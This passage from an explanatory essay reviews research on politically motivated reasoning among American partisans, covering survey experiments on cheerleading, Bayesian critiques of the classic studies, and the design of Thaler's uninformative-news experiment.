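# Politically Motivated Reasoning About Facts, and Whether People Notice It in Themselves

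## What is politically motivated reasoning, and what would it mean to notice it?

Politically motivated reasoning is the tendency to weigh evidence about a factual question in favour of the answer that suits one's own political side. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study it, often in the United States, where Republicans and Democrats disagree about questions of fact such as how much crime there is, what scientists think about the climate, and who works in the press. Most of this research aims to distinguish the tendency from more ordinary sources of disagreement and measure its strength. A smaller body of work concerns whether people know they do it.

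In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2022) put such questions to 897 American party supporters, recruited in June 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He classed them by which party they rated higher. The sample does not mirror the country, since 627 favoured the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. On each question participants gave their median belief, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below, and a closer guess raised their chance of a $10 bonus. Here are three of the questions, with each side's average guess.

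| Question | Republican supporters | Democratic supporters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2016 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 53 |
| Share of scientists who say climate change is mostly due to human activity | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Share of Republicans among journalists who belong to either main party | 37% | 42% | 19.8% |

The crime question gave a rate of 54 for 2008, just before the Democrat Barack Obama became president. So the average Republican supporter thought murder had risen a little under Obama, and the average Democratic supporter thought it had fallen by about 8 percent. The rate hardly changed, and the two sides were off by similar amounts. On climate, both sides guessed too low, and Democrats came closer. On the press, both sides guessed far too high. Each was off by at least seventeen points, while the gap between them was only five.

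Researchers call the difference between two parties' average answers a partisan gap. All three gaps run in the direction the parties' usual positions would suggest. Republicans guessed more crime under a Democratic president, less agreement among climate scientists and fewer Republicans in newsrooms than Democrats did. We can't tell from that pattern alone how people arrived at their guesses. Supporters of different parties follow different news, and some may shade an answer to show support for their side. They may also want a particular answer to be true, which may affect how they treat the evidence.

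### Wanting an answer

The psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the starting point for much of the later work. Kunda defined motivation as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. She distinguished accuracy motives, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it may be, from directional motives, the wish to reach a particular answer.

Experimenters can strengthen an accuracy motive by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them they will have to justify their judgement to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected this relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The warning worked only when it came before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they processed the evidence, not just how cautiously they answered.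 More careful thought helps only if people have a better method to use. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were thinking harder.

On Kunda's account, a directional motive works through the same mental processes but changes what people look for. They search memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and combine what they find into new arguments for it. A student who hopes to do well recalls past successes more readily than failures, then builds a theory of why someone with such a personality should succeed. McKenna's (2024) psychology dissertation, *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning*, describes one of Kunda's early experiments, in which participants read an article linking caffeine to a breast disease that affects women. Women doubted the evidence much more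 than men did, especially if they drank a lot of caffeine.

Kunda gave as much weight to the limit on this bias as to the bias itself. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they often give in when the evidence against it is strong enough. This limit also explains why the bias might be hard to notice. People who check their reasons for a belief will find the case they built, whereas they could easily notice if they had no reasons. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state. She argued that people do not realise that their goals steered their search for reasons, that they drew on only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had had a different goal.

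Some researchers say that all reasoning is motivated, since wanting to be accurate is itself a motive. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that most researchers use the term more narrowly, for cases in which a directional motive (a wish to reach a particular conclusion) outweighs the wish to be accurate and biases the conclusion. Politically motivated reasoning is motivated reasoning in this narrower sense, with a directional motive that comes from politics.

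### Why a party supporter has a stake in a fact

Coffee drinkers have an obvious reason to hope that caffeine is harmless, but it is less clear why voters should care whether the murder rate in 2016 was 50 or 56 per million. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) argues that some factual beliefs have come to signal membership in a group. Accepting that humans are heating the planet shows that a person belongs in some circles, and doubting it does the same in others. People depend on those circles for friendship and standing, so they accept or dismiss evidence in whatever way keeps their beliefs in line with the group's. Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition.

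One citizen's opinion about the climate has no measurable effect on the climate or on climate policy, so being wrong does that citizen almost no harm, while breaking with friends and family over the issue may do a good deal. Kahan concludes that politically motivated reasoning can be perfectly rational for the individual, however badly it serves the public. Because the error has so little effect on the person who makes it, an ordinary check on wishful thinking is also weaker. Someone who wrongly believes he is a gifted athlete will find out at his next race, but someone who is wrong about the murder rate faces no similar test.

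Identity protection would explain why the same people tend to hold beliefs that have no logical connection. Whether humans warm the planet and whether concealed handguns raise the homicide rate depend on separate evidence, yet a person's view on one is a good predictor of their view on the other. Kahan also describes an experiment that he ran with two colleagues. Members of the public read a scientist's credentials, such as a Harvard doctorate, a chair at MIT and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Half were told that the scientist thought the risk from global warming, nuclear waste or guns was high, and half that the scientist thought it was low. Although the credentials were the same, whether people called the scientist an expert depended heavily on whether the stated position matched the prevailing one among people who shared their cultural outlook.

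Someone could do this just because she is attached to her existing beliefs, with no thought of a group. That is confirmation bias, and Kahan insists on the difference. A person with confirmation bias judges new evidence by what she already believes, while a person protecting an identity judges it by what her group believes. The two usually look the same from outside, but a further experiment distinguishes them. People with strong pro-market views, who tend to doubt climate change, rated the evidence for it as much stronger after reading about geoengineering, a set of technical schemes for countering warming that might make limits on industry unnecessary. People with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading that emission limits should be tighter. An article about geoengineering contains almost nothing on whether humans caused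 warming, but it changes the political consequences of admitting that they did. The shifts went in opposite directions for the two groups, as the identity account predicts.

A person's party is still only a rough guide to what they want to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that some conservatives strongly favour climate policy, and that gun laws, though divisive in the United States, arouse little partisan feeling in many other countries. They also leave open whether identity is always involved, since researchers have found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to people's sense of self.

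### Where a wish can enter the sum

To say that people weigh evidence wrongly, one needs a standard for weighing it correctly. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a claim mean two chances in three that it is true, or 67 percent. A person's degree of belief before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the degree of belief afterwards is the posterior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Then

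$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

In an example of Kahan's, a man thinks the odds are 2 to 1 that humans are the main cause of climate change. He reads a study whose findings are three times as probable if he is right as if he is wrong. He should multiply his odds by three, which makes them 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent. This is called Bayesian updating. If the findings were equally probable either way, they would have no bearing on the claim, and his odds should stay at 2 to 1.

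Bayes' rule specifies how to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, but the reader has to choose that ratio by judging how good the study is. Kahan places the political motive in that judgment. A man who dislikes a study's conclusion may decide that its methods are poor and give it a ratio of 1. He then multiplies correctly and stays at 67 percent, but he chose the ratio because he disliked the conclusion.

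Thaler gives the wish a term of its own. His equation concerns judgements about whether a source is truthful, but it has the same shape for any claim:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} \times e^{\varphi d}$$

Here $d$ is how much more attractive the person finds the claim than its opposite, and it is negative if the claim is unwelcome. The weight $\varphi$, which Thaler calls susceptibility, is how strongly the person's wishes affect their updating. When $\varphi$ is zero, the last factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Suppose the factor is 2 for a reader who would like the climate study to be right and ½ for a reader who would not, and both begin at odds of 2 to 1. The first ends at 2 × 3 × 2, or 12 to 1, which is 92 percent. The second ends at 2 × 3 × ½, or 3 to 1, which is 75 percent, 17 points lower than the first after reading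 the same page.

Both readers moved towards the evidence, though. The reluctant one went from 67 to 75 percent and could truthfully say he had changed his mind because of a study he disliked. This kind of bias does not feel like stubbornness, so people who check themselves for stubbornness will miss it.

In this version, strong evidence overwhelms the wish. If the likelihood ratio were 100 instead of 3, both readers would end above 99 percent, which is consistent with Kunda's limit. If the group's position entirely replaced the merits of the evidence, as in the starkest reading of Kahan's model, no study would bring the two readers together. Wishes may also have distorted a person's earlier updates. Someone who updates perfectly today may therefore start from a prior shaped by years of small distortions, which inspecting today's reasoning would not reveal.

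### Four things that noticing can mean

Kahan includes the word "unconsciously" in his definition of motivated reasoning. Taken literally, that would mean that people never notice it, by definition. It is better to leave the word out and treat awareness as a question for evidence. We then have to specify which parts of motivated reasoning we mean, because people can be aware of some and not others.

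Suppose a Democratic supporter believes that murder fell sharply under Obama, reads that it barely changed, and finds reasons to distrust the figure. She may know that people bend evidence to suit their politics, and a researcher can check by asking her how much other people do it. But her answer is weak evidence that she notices it in herself, because people readily accuse others of bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, cite a series of studies in which people attributed disagreement to the other side's bias or ignorance.

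Whether people believe that they engage in politically motivated reasoning themselves is a separate question. Researchers study it by asking people to rate their own bias and other people's on the same scale. People usually rate themselves as less biased than others, a result called the bias blind spot. The comparison can show that a group as a whole underestimates its own bias, since its members cannot on average be less biased than the group's average. It cannot show which members are wrong, because some people who claim to be fair are fair.

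She may also admit to the failing in general but miss it when she decides that the murder figure must come from a bad source. Studies that Cusimano and Lombrozo review find that people acknowledge having been biased in the past but deny that bias affects what they believe now. Testing whether people notice their bias requires measuring both how far a wish distorted a judgement and what the person says about its influence. Without the first measurement, we can't tell whether a denial is true. McKenna therefore asked people, straight after each of a series of judgements, whether their wishes had influenced them, and compared the answers with how far the judgements had shifted and with what other participants inferred about them.

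In the most demanding sense, a person notices her politically motivated reasoning when she foresees that her wishes will distort her judgement, sees that this will leave her worse off, and takes precautions. She might decide what figure would change her mind before she looks it up, or ask a Republican friend to check her reasoning. She might also refuse to pay much for news that she expects to misread. Economists call people who foresee their own failings sophisticated and those who do not naive; plainer terms are aware and unaware. The evidence for this kind of noticing consists of choices, mainly how much people will pay for information and which precautions they take. Thaler, for example, had half of his participants bid for a message about one of the questions. Choices that cost money are harder to make for show than answers on a rating scale, but they are also ambiguous, because a low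 bid can come from boredom as easily as from self-knowledge.

A person can notice bias in one of these senses without noticing it in the others. A researcher who keeps herself from knowing which patients received the drug is guarding against a bias she may never have noticed in herself. Other people notice a bias and do nothing about it. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that participants who judged evidence more harshly for moral reasons tended to acknowledge it and to say that the influence was about right. Many political beliefs matter morally to the people who hold them, so someone who takes no precautions may have noticed the bias and decided to keep it.

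## Why is a partisan gap in factual answers not proof of motivated reasoning?

A partisan gap in factual answers isn't enough to show that politics distorted anyone's judgement, which researchers have to establish before asking whether people notice the distortion. Some party supporters may not believe the answers they give, and others may have reached theirs honestly, from different information or sources. Researchers can test for insincere answers by giving people a reason to answer accurately, usually money. Honest disagreement is much harder to rule out, and psychologists, political scientists and philosophers still disagree about how to do it.

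### Answers that people may not believe

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, interviewers for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent. More than 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. In 2002, the political scientist Larry Bartels read these answers as evidence that party loyalty biases what people perceive. Prior, Sood and Khanna suspected in *You Cannot be Serious* (2015) that many partisans who give such answers know better, or could work it out. Researchers use the terms expressive responding and cheerleading for survey answers that people give to support their side without fully believing them.

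Prior and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. A random group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. The researchers then counted errors that favored the respondent's party and errors that went against it. Because George W. Bush was president, guessing unemployment too low favored a Republican's party and went against a Democrat's. Without payment, 39.6 percent of answers were errors that favored the respondent's party and 28.1 percent were errors that went against it, a difference of 11.5 points. Payment cut the difference to 6.1 points.

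In 2008 the researchers offered another group no money, but told them on screen that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked them to be as accurate as they could. The partisan gap that year was 9.9 points with neither the money nor the message, 3.8 with the money and 3.4 with the message. Each group had only 200 to 250 people, so these figures are rough, but the message seems to have worked about as well as the money.

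Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) got much the same result in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* with different questions, including some about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They placed every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average Republican and the average Democrat. In their first experiment, each correct answer earned a lottery ticket worth about 17 cents, and the gap fell from 12 percent of the scale to 5 percent. In the second, participants earned between 10 cents and $1 per correct answer, and the gap fell from 15 percent to 6 percent, with an 80 percent reduction at $1.

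Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know", though less than for a correct answer. Anyone with even a vague idea would have earned more on average by guessing, yet people chose "don't know" 46 percent of the time. When the option was available but paid nothing, people chose it 15 percent of the time. Many answers in an ordinary survey therefore probably come from people who know they have no idea and guess anyway.

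*Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviewed nine experiments of this kind, including those Bullock helped run. The gap shrank by at least half in six of them. Simple pleas for accuracy were less reliable than Prior's results suggest, since two other teams found no clear effect.

### Why payment sometimes changes very little

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, used a similar method and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested claims the parties were then disputing, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Participants chose one of five news articles to read on each topic before judging the claim true or false, and a random group earned 50 cents for each correct answer. The money narrowed the partisan gap only slightly and had no effect on which articles people chose. According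 to Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, 855 of the 2,700 participants also let the researchers track their web browsing, and the slant of what they read online matched their choices in the survey.

A follow-up, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, applied the same design to COVID-19 in July 2020, with 1,447 party supporters. Without payment, Democrats and Republicans differed in accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the COVID questions and by 32 points on other disputed topics, such as voter fraud and crime by immigrants. Offering $1 per correct answer raised accuracy on the COVID questions by only 3 points, and offering 25 cents raised it by 1 point, which could be chance. On the other topics, each offer raised accuracy by 4 or 5 points.

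The size of the payment can't explain the contrast, because the same $1 that removed 80 percent of the gap in one experiment did very little in the other. The topics probably explain more of it. Hardly anyone knows the federal debt or the poverty rate, and fewer than 3 percent of Prior's respondents could put the poverty rate within one point of the truth. People who don't know a figure may give whatever answer suits their party, and a little money or a polite request is enough to stop them. But Republicans asked in July 2020 whether official figures exaggerated COVID deaths had heard months of argument on the subject, and in this experiment had just read an article they chose themselves. If they thought they knew the answer, the $1 only gave them another reason to say it.

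One of Prior's results fits this explanation. When the researchers mentioned President Bush in the questions, the effect of money and appeals fell by about half, though a difference that size could easily be chance. Contested topics may weaken that effect in the same way, even when the questions don't mention the president.

The studies' methods also account for some of the contrast. Bullock and colleagues set aside questions on which the unpaid group showed no partisan gap. Some of the remaining gaps will have been partly due to chance and would have shrunk in any other group, paid or not, so payment looks a little more effective than it is. If a similar number of people cheerlead on every topic, they will also account for a smaller share of a 30-point gap than of a 12-point one.

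### What payment cannot show

A partisan gap in factual answers can arise without politically motivated reasoning. Consider a Republican who says that unemployment rose under Obama, when it fell. He may know that it fell and say otherwise, which is called cheerleading and involves no distortion of belief. He may not know, and search his memory in a way that turns up mostly bad news about Obama, which Bullock and Lenz call congenial inference. Or he may have no wish in the matter and apply a rule he believes, that Republicans run the economy better, which may be a mistake without being a motivated one. Only congenial inference is politically motivated reasoning. Payment for correct answers could change his answer in any of these cases, by making him more honest or by making him think harder. So, as Bullock and Lenz explain, if payment removes half of a gap, it doesn't follow that half of the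 gap consisted of people saying things they didn't believe.

The share of correct answers helps a little in telling whether people are hiding what they know, because paying them for correct answers should then raise it. In Prior's 2004 survey, it rose from 31.5 to 37.2 percent. In 2008 it rose by only 2.4 points with money, which could be chance, and by 0.2 with the note. The note mostly raised the share of errors that went against people's own party, from 28.4 to 31.6 percent. It looks as though people who didn't know the answer were correcting for their own partisanship and some overcorrected, whereas people who had been hiding what they knew would have given more correct answers.

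Another worry is that paid participants might give whatever answer they think academics regard as correct. If so, payment should have its largest effect on questions whose right answer favours the Democrats, since people tend to expect professors to be liberal. Bullock and Lenz report that payment instead had more effect when the right answer favoured the Republicans.

The partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers does not measure motivated reasoning either. People who follow different news can sincerely hold different beliefs, and give different answers even when paid to be right, without having distorted any evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan raises a different objection in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, on the blog Bet On It. Nobody pays voters to be right, so the unpaid condition is the realistic one for studying how people behave in elections.

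A question that needs no memory or inference helps isolate cheerleading. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a survey of 1,388 American adults that included such a question. The survey ran over the two days after Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Half of the respondents saw two unlabelled photographs of inauguration crowds, one from Trump's and one from Obama's, and were asked which photograph had more people in it. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15 percent of Trump voters chose the Trump photograph, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of people who had not voted.

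The other half had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41 percent of Trump voters got it wrong, against 8 percent of Clinton voters. Some of them may have been guessing sincerely, so this question is weaker evidence of insincerity. On the simpler question, the error rates of the other two groups suggest how many people click the wrong photograph through carelessness. Subtracting those from the Trump voters' error rate leaves 12 or 13 points that are hard to explain except as cheerleading. Ross and Levy, in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study after a delay and found the same effect, though smaller. The original study shows that cheerleading happens, but the conditions could hardly have been better for it, and 85 percent of Trump voters still answered the simpler question correctly.

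Other attempts to isolate cheerleading have also found modest amounts. Bullock and Lenz describe an experiment in which the political scientist Adam Berinsky gave one group a list of statements and another group the same list plus the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim. He asked people only how many of the statements they believed, so nobody had to admit believing any particular one. The difference between the groups' averages implied that 37 percent of Republicans believed the claim, compared with 44 percent who agreed with it when asked directly. By that estimate, 7 percent of Republicans were cheerleading, or more if the anonymity didn't reassure everyone.

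How people act when mistakes have consequences also suggests that many partisan beliefs are sincere. Bullock and Lenz cite research on mutual fund managers, who invested more in companies run by people of their own party even though it lowered their returns, and on parents, who seemed to vaccinate their children at higher rates when their own party held the presidency. However, a well-known finding that people spend more after their party wins an election has not held up, because a later study traced most of the effect to odd data from one state in one year.

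The newest study, *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025), used invented falsehoods that nobody could have heard before. They came in matched pairs and made one party or the other look bad. The same people answered questions about such claims eight times during and after the 2020 election season. People who answer surveys to cheer for their party should report hearing and believing more of the inventions about the other side. On the whole, people reported hearing and believing both kinds at similar rates, which suggests that expressive responding is relatively rare. The partisan bias grew modestly close to the election, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed in how much they believed. Motivated reasoning should also have led people to believe the inventions about their opponents more readily.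 At least for unfamiliar claims in a survey, there was little sign of either expressive responding or motivated reasoning.

Cheerleading can also distort experiments on how people handle evidence. Khanna and Sood (2017) asked people what conclusion a set of numbers supported and paid a random group a small amount to report it accurately. Some of the unpaid participants who seemed to have misread the numbers had understood them but still gave the answer that suited their politics. Experiments of this kind may therefore overstate how far politics affects people's thinking if they don't pay for accuracy.

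### The classic experiments on evidence

If most people mean most of what they say, their sincere beliefs still need explaining. For a long time the main evidence that motives shape those beliefs came from experiments in which opposing groups read the same material. The best known is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave 24 Stanford undergraduates who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it short reports of two made-up studies on whether executions deter murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Each student read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not, and the experimenters varied which was which so that each method supported deterrence for half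 of the students.

Students on each side found the study that supported their view more convincing and better conducted. Both sides criticised the same methods, each when the results went against its own view. Although everyone had read one study on each side, at the end the supporters said they had become more supportive and the opponents said they had become more opposed.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge extended the idea to politics, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They told students to put their feelings aside and judge the arguments fairly, but the students still rated arguments for their own position as stronger. They also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and when they wrote down their thoughts, most of that extra effort went into objections. When they could choose what to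 read and could see only the name of the group behind each argument, they leaned towards groups on their own side. Their attitudes also became more extreme, mainly among those who knew more about politics or began with strong views.

The students differed in what they believed as well as in what they wanted, so these results may not show motivated reasoning, even though they look like it and many researchers took them that way.

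### Two readers with no wishes at all

Suppose Dana, who votes Democratic, and Rick, who votes Republican, read in a newspaper that the murder rate fell under Obama. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly and have no preference about whether the claim is true. Both assume that the paper is either reliable and reports the truth, or careless and no more accurate than a coin toss.

Suppose first that Dana and Rick each think murder is as likely to have fallen as not. They disagree only about the newspaper, which Dana thinks is 80 percent likely to be reliable and Rick thinks is 20 percent likely to be. If murder fell, Dana expects the paper to report it with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, because a reliable paper would always report the fall and a careless one would do so half the time. If murder didn't fall, only a careless paper would report that it had, so the probability is 0.1. Her likelihood ratio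 is 9, and she ends up 90 percent sure that murder fell. For Rick the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so his ratio is 1.5 and he ends up 60 percent sure. Both have treated the same report fairly, but they now disagree by 30 percentage points.

Now suppose that they agree about the paper, giving it a 50 percent chance of being reliable, but disagree about murder.

| | Dana | Rick |
|---|---|---|
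| Chance that murder fell, before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the paper is reliable, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of the report | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that the paper is reliable, after the report | 62% | 29% |
| Chance that murder fell, after the report | 92% | 43% |

Dana's trust in the paper goes up and Rick's goes down, because a paper that prints something you think is probably false gives you some reason to doubt it. If a researcher asked them to rate the source, the Democrat would praise it and the Republican would dismiss it, much as Lord's students did with their studies. But the report shifted both readers' odds by the same factor of three, and Rick's belief moved further in percentage points.

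Two people can read the same report and move in opposite directions. Suppose Dana and Rick each give a claim about murder a 50 percent chance of being true, and then a newspaper reports that it is true. Both assume that a reliable paper prints the truth and an unreliable one prints the reverse. If Dana gives the paper an 80 percent chance of being reliable and Rick gives it 20 percent, the report takes her to 80 percent and him to 20. So even polarization, which seems like the clearest sign of bias, can come from two people who reason well but disagree about who tells the truth.

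### The case against the classic designs

The political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green reviewed studies that claimed to show people resisting unwelcome information in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias* (1999). They found that many of the results were what Bayesians with different prior beliefs would produce. If people doubt evidence because it conflicts with things they already have reason to believe, their doubt doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

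*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019), by James Druckman and Mary McGrath, argues that people who want only to be accurate still have to decide which evidence is credible. If conservatives trust climate scientists less than liberals do, they will discount a report from climate scientists even when they are trying to get the answer right. In that case, a campaign to make people care more about accuracy would achieve little, while a messenger they trusted might achieve a lot.

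Random assignment often doesn't solve the problem, as Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand explain in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). In a typical experiment, researchers randomly decide whether a piece of evidence favours a participant's party. Because party and belief are correlated, this also affects whether the evidence fits what the participant already believes. The experiment then shows that the evidence's conclusion affected people's judgement, but not whether this was because of its political appeal or its plausibility. Kahan's experiment with the scientist's credentials has this problem. Someone who is already convinced that the planet is warming has a reason to think less of a scientist who says the risk is low, even if nobody in her circle cares about the climate.

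The political scientist Andrew Little argues in *Detecting Motivated Reasoning* (2021) that for any person whose wishes distort her beliefs, there is a Bayesian with no such wishes and a different prior who would reach the same conclusion from every possible piece of evidence. The reader who hoped that the climate study was right began at odds of 2 to 1. The study's likelihood ratio of 3 tripled those odds and her wish doubled them, which took her to 12 to 1. A Bayesian who began at 4 to 1 would also end at 12 to 1. The two would end at the same odds whatever the study's likelihood ratio. If it were 10, for example, both would end at 40 to 1.

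A study that ignores people's priors can find bias where there is none, but a study that measures them can still miss real bias. Suppose a reader wants a claim to be true, and this has already influenced her when she gives her prior odds as 4 to 1. She then sees evidence that should triple those odds and moves to 12 to 1, exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so the researcher concludes that she is unbiased. Researchers can detect the influence of her wish only if it changes between measurements, so Little and Salvatore Nunnari have run experiments that vary the order of events.

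### Can people foresee their own polarization and still be rational?

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can be rational even when they can predict how their views will polarize. Two people might drift apart without being able to say in advance which way the next report would push them, but people often can say. Someone who joins a campaign group can be fairly sure that a year later she will be more convinced of its cause. On the usual view, a Bayesian could never be in that position, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average over everything she might learn, she ought to be more confident today.

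Dorst argues that this rule fails when evidence is hard to read, and his main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a coin and shows you a string of letters with gaps. Some English word fits the gaps if the coin landed heads, and none does if it landed tails. When you find a word you can be certain of heads, but when you don't, you may have missed one. Suppose that people find a word half the time when there is one. Suppose too that people who miss a word are left with a feeling that the string looks like something, so that they are reasonably two-thirds confident of heads, while people looking at a string that no word fits are reasonably one-third confident.

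All of these people have moved from 50 percent towards the truth. But if the coin landed heads, their average confidence in heads is about 83 percent, halfway between 100 and 67, and if it landed tails, their average is 33 percent. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the overall average is 58 percent, so anyone about to do the puzzle can expect to end up leaning towards heads. If the rule is reversed, so that a word exists only when the coin lands tails, people will end up leaning towards tails. Two groups who do opposite versions of the puzzle will predictably drift apart, even though everyone became more accurate.

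Looking for a flaw in an argument is a similar kind of search. If you find one, you know the argument is flawed, but if you don't, you can't be sure whether the argument is sound or you missed something. It is reasonable to search hardest where you expect to find a flaw, usually in studies you disagree with. Taber and Lodge's students searched harder for flaws in arguments they disliked, and on Dorst's account this could have pushed their views apart without anyone reasoning badly.

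The argument assumes that people who miss a word end up two-thirds confident that one exists, while people searching a string with no word end up one-third confident. If they could tell which level they were at, they could work out whether a word exists. Dorst replies that people often can't be sure how confident their evidence entitles them to be. Someone who distrusted her feeling of confidence could drop to one-third after every failed search. Her average would then stay at exactly 50 percent, but she would lose whatever information the feeling carried. The puzzle can't show whether political arguments work the same way. If they do, a person who correctly predicts that an argument will make her more partisan has not admitted to any bias.

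### What defenders of motivated reasoning say

Lord, Ross and Lepper anticipated part of the criticism. They accepted that it is reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a well-founded belief. But they objected to people giving evidence more or less weight because of a belief and then using that evidence as further support for the same belief.

Rick may properly lower his trust in the newspaper to 29 percent after reading its report. But if he then reweighs the same report as though he had always trusted the paper 29 percent, its likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.8, and he ends up 31 percent sure that murder fell instead of 43 percent. He has counted his prior twice, an error that a precise enough experiment could detect. The experiment wouldn't show that politics was the reason, though, since someone who is merely attached to her opinions could make the same mistake about a subject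 with no political meaning.

The students' polarization would be stronger evidence, but it was measured by asking them how much their views had changed, and people can easily misremember or exaggerate such a change. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran versions of the experiment with larger samples and found no sign that contrary evidence pushed people further from the position it supported.

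Bartels offered a different defence in his 2002 article, arguing that Bayesians who see the same evidence for long enough should come to agree, whatever their priors. Republicans and Democrats live through the same recessions and falls in unemployment, but their answers often move in parallel without getting closer, which he took as a sign of bias. John Bullock replied in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009) that Bayesians need not converge if the thing they are estimating keeps changing, and that they can even move apart for a while. Bartels's argument also assumes that Republicans and Democrats see the same evidence, which Peterson and Iyengar's browsing data make doubtful.

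A more promising approach is to change the motive while keeping the evidence the same. Kahan's geoengineering experiment did this, and it is hard to see which prior belief would have moved pro-market and anti-market readers in opposite directions. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, similarly varied the setting and found that evidence persuades partisans less when the setting is hostile. But changing a motive usually changes some beliefs too, and a critic could answer that hostility does this by giving people some reason to trust an insulting source less.

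Defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation can also reply that the priors may be motivated, since Rick's low opinion of the newspaper may come from twenty years of disliking what it printed. Critics can grant this and still point out that nobody has measured how his opinion formed.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would have to pay people for accurate beliefs, so that cheerleading costs them money. The payment rule matters as much as the amount, because people should earn the most when they report exactly how confident they are. The experimenter would also need to fix the strength of the evidence and explain it to participants. This would remove the disagreement over sources that separates Dana from Rick, and it would leave no hidden flaws to search for, so Dorst's explanation would not apply.

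The researcher would then need to know what Bayes' rule requires of each participant, given their prior, and whether departures from it match their politics. To meet Little's objection, the wish to believe a particular answer would have to affect beliefs after the prior is recorded, or differ between people with the same prior. Comparing political questions with neutral ones would help show whether politics was responsible, since people who are merely stubborn or bad at arithmetic should make errors on both.

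Ordinary news meets almost none of these conditions, because nobody tells readers how often a newspaper is wrong. An experiment has to create them. Thaler's does this by centring each message on the participant's median belief, so that a truthful source and a lying one are equally likely to have sent it.

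## What do people do with a message that carries no information?

The simplest way to control the strength of evidence is to give people a message that carries no information. Such a message should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, so any change is an error, and errors that follow party lines suggest a directional motive. Thaler used this idea in an experiment he ran online on 25 and 26 June 2018. The final paper appeared in 2024 in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*.

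### One round of the experiment

In the murder question, a hypothetical Republican supporter reads that the rate was 54 per million in 2008 and has to guess the rate in 2016. Her median belief is 56. She also gives a lower and an upper figure for the middle half of her beliefs, so she thinks there is an even chance that the answer falls between them. On average, she earns the most by reporting all three numbers honestly.

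A computer then picks, with equal probability, either True News, which always sends a correct message, or Fake News, which always sends an incorrect one. She doesn't learn which source it picked. She receives the message "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 56." The only other possible message has "less" in place of "greater".

Finally, she gives a trust rating, which is her estimate from 0/10 to 10/10 of the chance that the message came from True News. She again earns the most by answering honestly. The actual rate was 53, so her message came from Fake News, though she has no way of knowing that. Each participant answered 14 questions, and the computer picked the source separately for each one.

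### Why the message is worthless as evidence

The participant thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 56, and the two sources are equally likely. That gives four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter.

| | Source is True News | Source is Fake News |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rate is above 56 | She reads "greater" | She reads "less" |
| Murder rate is below 56 | She reads "less" | She reads "greater" |

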